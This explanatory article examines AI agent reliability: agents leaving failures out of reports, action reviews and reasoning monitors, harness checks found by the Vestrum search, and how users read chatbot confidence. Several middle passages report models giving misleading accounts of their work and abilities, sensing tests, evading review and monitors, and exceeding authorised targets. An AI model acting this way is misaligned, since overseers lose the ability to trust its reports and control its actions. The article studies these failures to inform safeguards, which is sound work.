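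Later checks can miss such an omission. Suppose an agent has to total a company's sales from twelve monthly files, finds only eleven, and reports the total of those. A verifier that compares the total with the eleven files will find it correct. The user also needs to know that a file was missing, but checking the sentences already in the report won't add that information.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but the agent may not follow them. Ordinary code could catch some of the omissions more reliably by recording every failed command and missing file and attaching the list to the agent's report. The list would also include failures the agent had worked around, so the user would have to work out which ones mattered. It would miss any obstacle that produces no error message, such as a file containing last year's figures.

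An agent may also lose track of what went wrong. When a long task fills the *context window*, the text a model can read at once, the software usually replaces earlier work with a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. In an experimental version of Codex, the model can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. This should help it give a full account at the end, though it could still choose to leave out the failures.

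Other kinds of reporting have improved. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about its own capabilities 12.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A new model can evidently describe its abilities more accurately than its predecessor but its failures less accurately, so developers need to test the two separately.

A company can also refuse to release a model that reports dishonestly. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet safety standards, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This check blocks the whole model, but it depends on tests that bring out the behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that test scores will therefore become more misleading, and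 that a similar score for a newer model is a step backwards. The signs of awareness make good test results weaker evidence about ordinary use, though they do not establish on their own that the model behaves worse outside tests.

### When an agent asks first

An agent that stops to ask what the user wants may have to wait hours for a reply. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses the context to fill routine gaps and asks only when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where it can, but waits before making a consequential decision.

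This resembles the threshold rule for abstention, because the confidence an agent needs before going ahead depends on the harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about which customer records to delete may do far more harm than a wrong guess about what to name a new file. The weak point is that the model itself judges which decisions are consequential. OpenAI's announcement describes the behaviour but gives no figures for how often the model asks, or how often it fails to ask when it should.

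### Reviewing actions before they take effect

Codex also has an automatic review that can deny an action the agent wants to take. OpenAI tested it on tasks in which a model operates a computer, chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The figures are rates of unintended outcomes:

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
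| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |

The review removed about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes but only a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's. This may be because the newer model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, and those that remain are harder to recognise. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when models checked the answers of stronger models. But GPT-6 Astra's rates, 2.4% before the review and 1.8% after it, are so low that chance may have affected the result. In a test of 1,000 tasks, the difference would be six tasks.

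GPT-6 Astra did better without the review than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, so changing the model helped more than adding the review. Rates of misbehavior should be much lower in ordinary use, because few users set tasks designed to provoke it.

A review is binding only if the agent cannot get around it. In one test, OpenAI made the review possible to evade and set tasks that an agent could complete only by evading it. GPT-6 Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 0.29% of the time. Another test gave models a cybersecurity task that was difficult or impossible to complete within the limits set. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that stays within its limits here has to accept failing the task, which is equivalent to abstaining from a question.

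OpenAI also runs classifiers on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions while people are using it, and these automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fewer flags could mean better behaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to see. The other tests support the first explanation, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's when the models were told to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs.

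In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to become nearly useless where it matters most, but he thinks monitoring both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. Actions are harder to disguise because an agent has to issue a command to delete a file. But the command alone may not show whether the user wanted the file deleted.

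### Where in a long task to check

OpenAI's tests compare an agent with and without a particular check. Parashar and colleagues instead let a program search for useful checks and other improvements. Their system, Vestrum, modifies an agent's harness, including what the model retrieves, how it divides the work, what it records and what it verifies.

Vestrum starts with full records of one to ten long tasks. A language model reads each failure, finds where the error began and describes it in general terms, such as "changed the code before establishing what must stay the same". It then proposes a change at that point in the process. A filter rejects proposals that merely copy facts from the practice tasks. The system tries the remaining changes together and keeps them only if they improve the results enough. Vestrum can put a check at any stage or use none, so its search gives some evidence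 about where checks are useful.

The researchers ran separate searches for five benchmarks. Two used Claude Code, and the other three used GAM, a memory system that records a stream of information and retrieves from it later. Scores on new tasks rose in all five. Four of the final designs included a self-check:

| Benchmark | When the check runs | What it requires | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
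| AMA-Bench: questions about an agent's past actions | When the system writes a note to memory | The note must match its source | Repaired 17 of the 18 notes examined |
| LoCoMo: questions about long conversations | When the system merges evidence | The evidence must support each claim | Scored 0.796, against 0.763–0.770 in two other positions |
| UltraHorizon: finding an environment's hidden rules | Before the agent commits to a rule | The rule must fit the logged observations | Score fell from 70.8 to 64.1 without it, on one type of task |
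| Terminal-Bench 4 Hard: software tasks | Before the first edit to an existing file | A statement of what must stay true, and a script to test it | Not measured |

All four run before the final answer, and the three on the memory benchmarks compare an intermediate result with recorded evidence. The search dropped the checks that reviewed every finished answer. On AMA-Bench, one such auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers. It corrected five wrong answers and made nine right ones wrong, a net loss of 3.3 percentage points. The other 68 rewrites didn't change whether the answer was right. On LoCoMo, an auditor changed 22 answers, improving two and making six worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a hedge.

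The timing of the checks explains their results better than whether they used evidence, since the AMA-Bench auditor compared each answer with the raw files and was still not among the successful checks. If the system corrects a note as it writes it, every later answer that uses the note benefits, whereas correcting a finished answer helps only that answer. The auditors could also rewrite the answers they checked, so, as with the revisions in Zhang's study, they could make a right answer wrong but couldn't make it more correct.

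There is still little evidence against final auditors. Together, the two auditors repaired seven answers and broke 15. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time. The trials used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both well behind current models. A more selective auditor, which checked only answers to questions about counts and the state of things, repaired six answers and broke four. The search later replaced this auditor with the check on memory notes.

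Parashar and colleagues also measured how much the successful checks contributed to the final designs. On LoCoMo, accuracy was 71.5% with the original system, 75.1% with the new design and 73.2% with the new design without its checks. On the UltraHorizon tasks in the table, the scores were 56.5, 70.8 and 64.1, in the same order. The checks accounted for about half of the improvement in both cases. The rest came from generative stages, such as searching again when the evidence was insufficient or recording where each piece of evidence came from.

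On Terminal-Bench, the share of hidden tests passed rose from 63.7% to 70.3% with the new design, but the check may not have contributed to the gain. The check requires the agent to write a statement and a script before editing, and the design's repair procedure already led the agent to do so. The check could still be useful if another model followed the procedure less closely.

One of the changes could even lead the model to answer questions it should decline. The LoCoMo design includes an instruction to give the best-supported answer, which helps on questions that have one. But the researchers left the benchmark's unanswerable questions out of the test, so the reported improvement applies only to answerable questions.

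### Costs in computing and delay

Checks add to the cost of every task, including those that would have gone well without them. The final Vestrum design for Terminal-Bench cost only 3% more to run than plain Claude Code, but the search for it took at least three passes. The reported pass cost $123.50, including its test runs.

Designs that relied on reviewing finished work cost more and achieved less. They arose when Parashar and colleagues removed parts of the search to see what each part did. The table compares three of the designs on the practice tasks. A test counts as gained if plain Claude Code failed it in every run and the new design passed it in every run, and as lost in the opposite case:

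| What the search produced | Tests gained | Tests lost | Cost relative to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair procedures, the check before editing, and a rule for choosing a numerical scale | 16 | 1 | 1.32 times |
| Adversarial checks and a reviewer that had not written the work | 2 | 0 | 1.7 times |
| An audit checklist and a two-stage audit | 1 | 0 | 2.1 times |

The comparison favours the full search, because the reduced versions also lacked other useful parts of it, such as lessons from earlier passes and a trial run to pick out the failures that a better procedure could fix. With only one search of each kind, luck may also explain part of the difference. The table is stronger evidence that final reviews are expensive than that they can never be worth the money.

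A system can save money by running a check only where it is likely to matter. On LoCoMo, the check on claims ran for 12–13% of test questions and changed something in 4–5%, roughly a third of the cases it examined. The auditor on AMA-Bench examined everything and changed two-thirds of it, mostly to no effect.

Monitoring cannot be so selective, because misbehaviour may occur in any task. OpenAI monitors all external use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools, which it says comes "with significant compute cost". It also warns that its extra safety checks can slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action and let the task continue, but the task stops for developers who call the model from their own software.

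False alarms add up quickly over a long task. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one legitimate action in 1,000, independently each time. An agent that takes 200 legitimate actions then has an 18% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once. Reducing that chance to 2% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 actions. A rate that would hardly trouble someone asking a chatbot single questions can therefore make a long-running agent frustrating, and a frustrated user may switch the check off or approve every request without reading it.

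### How users read an answer's confidence

Even a well-calibrated system can mislead users who misjudge its confidence. In experiments published in 2025 by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, people saw questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

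Both problems became smaller when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. A system that calculates a confidence score should therefore match the wording of the whole answer to it. If a model writes three confident paragraphs and the software adds "60% confidence" underneath, readers may well be guided by the paragraphs. But matching the wording to the score helps only to the extent that the score is accurate. If a false answer gets a high score, this method will make readers more confident in it.

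People who ask chatbots everyday questions usually get no confidence score with the answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the answers to 22 of those questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff assessed the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

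Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions. When answers failed, it was often because they left out qualifications. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

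These failures would get past different checks. Repeating the question may reveal an answer that changes from Sunday to Monday, but a person who asks once sees only one confident answer. Repetition would not reveal an outdated figure that stays the same.

An answer that ignores national differences can look well calibrated. England has about 84% of the United Kingdom's population, so if everyone in the UK asked the same question, a rule that applies only in England would be right for about 84% of them. A model that gave that rule with 84% confidence would be calibrated on average but wrong for everyone in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Naming the country the rule applies to would help those users more than a percentage would, because they would know the answer doesn't apply to them.
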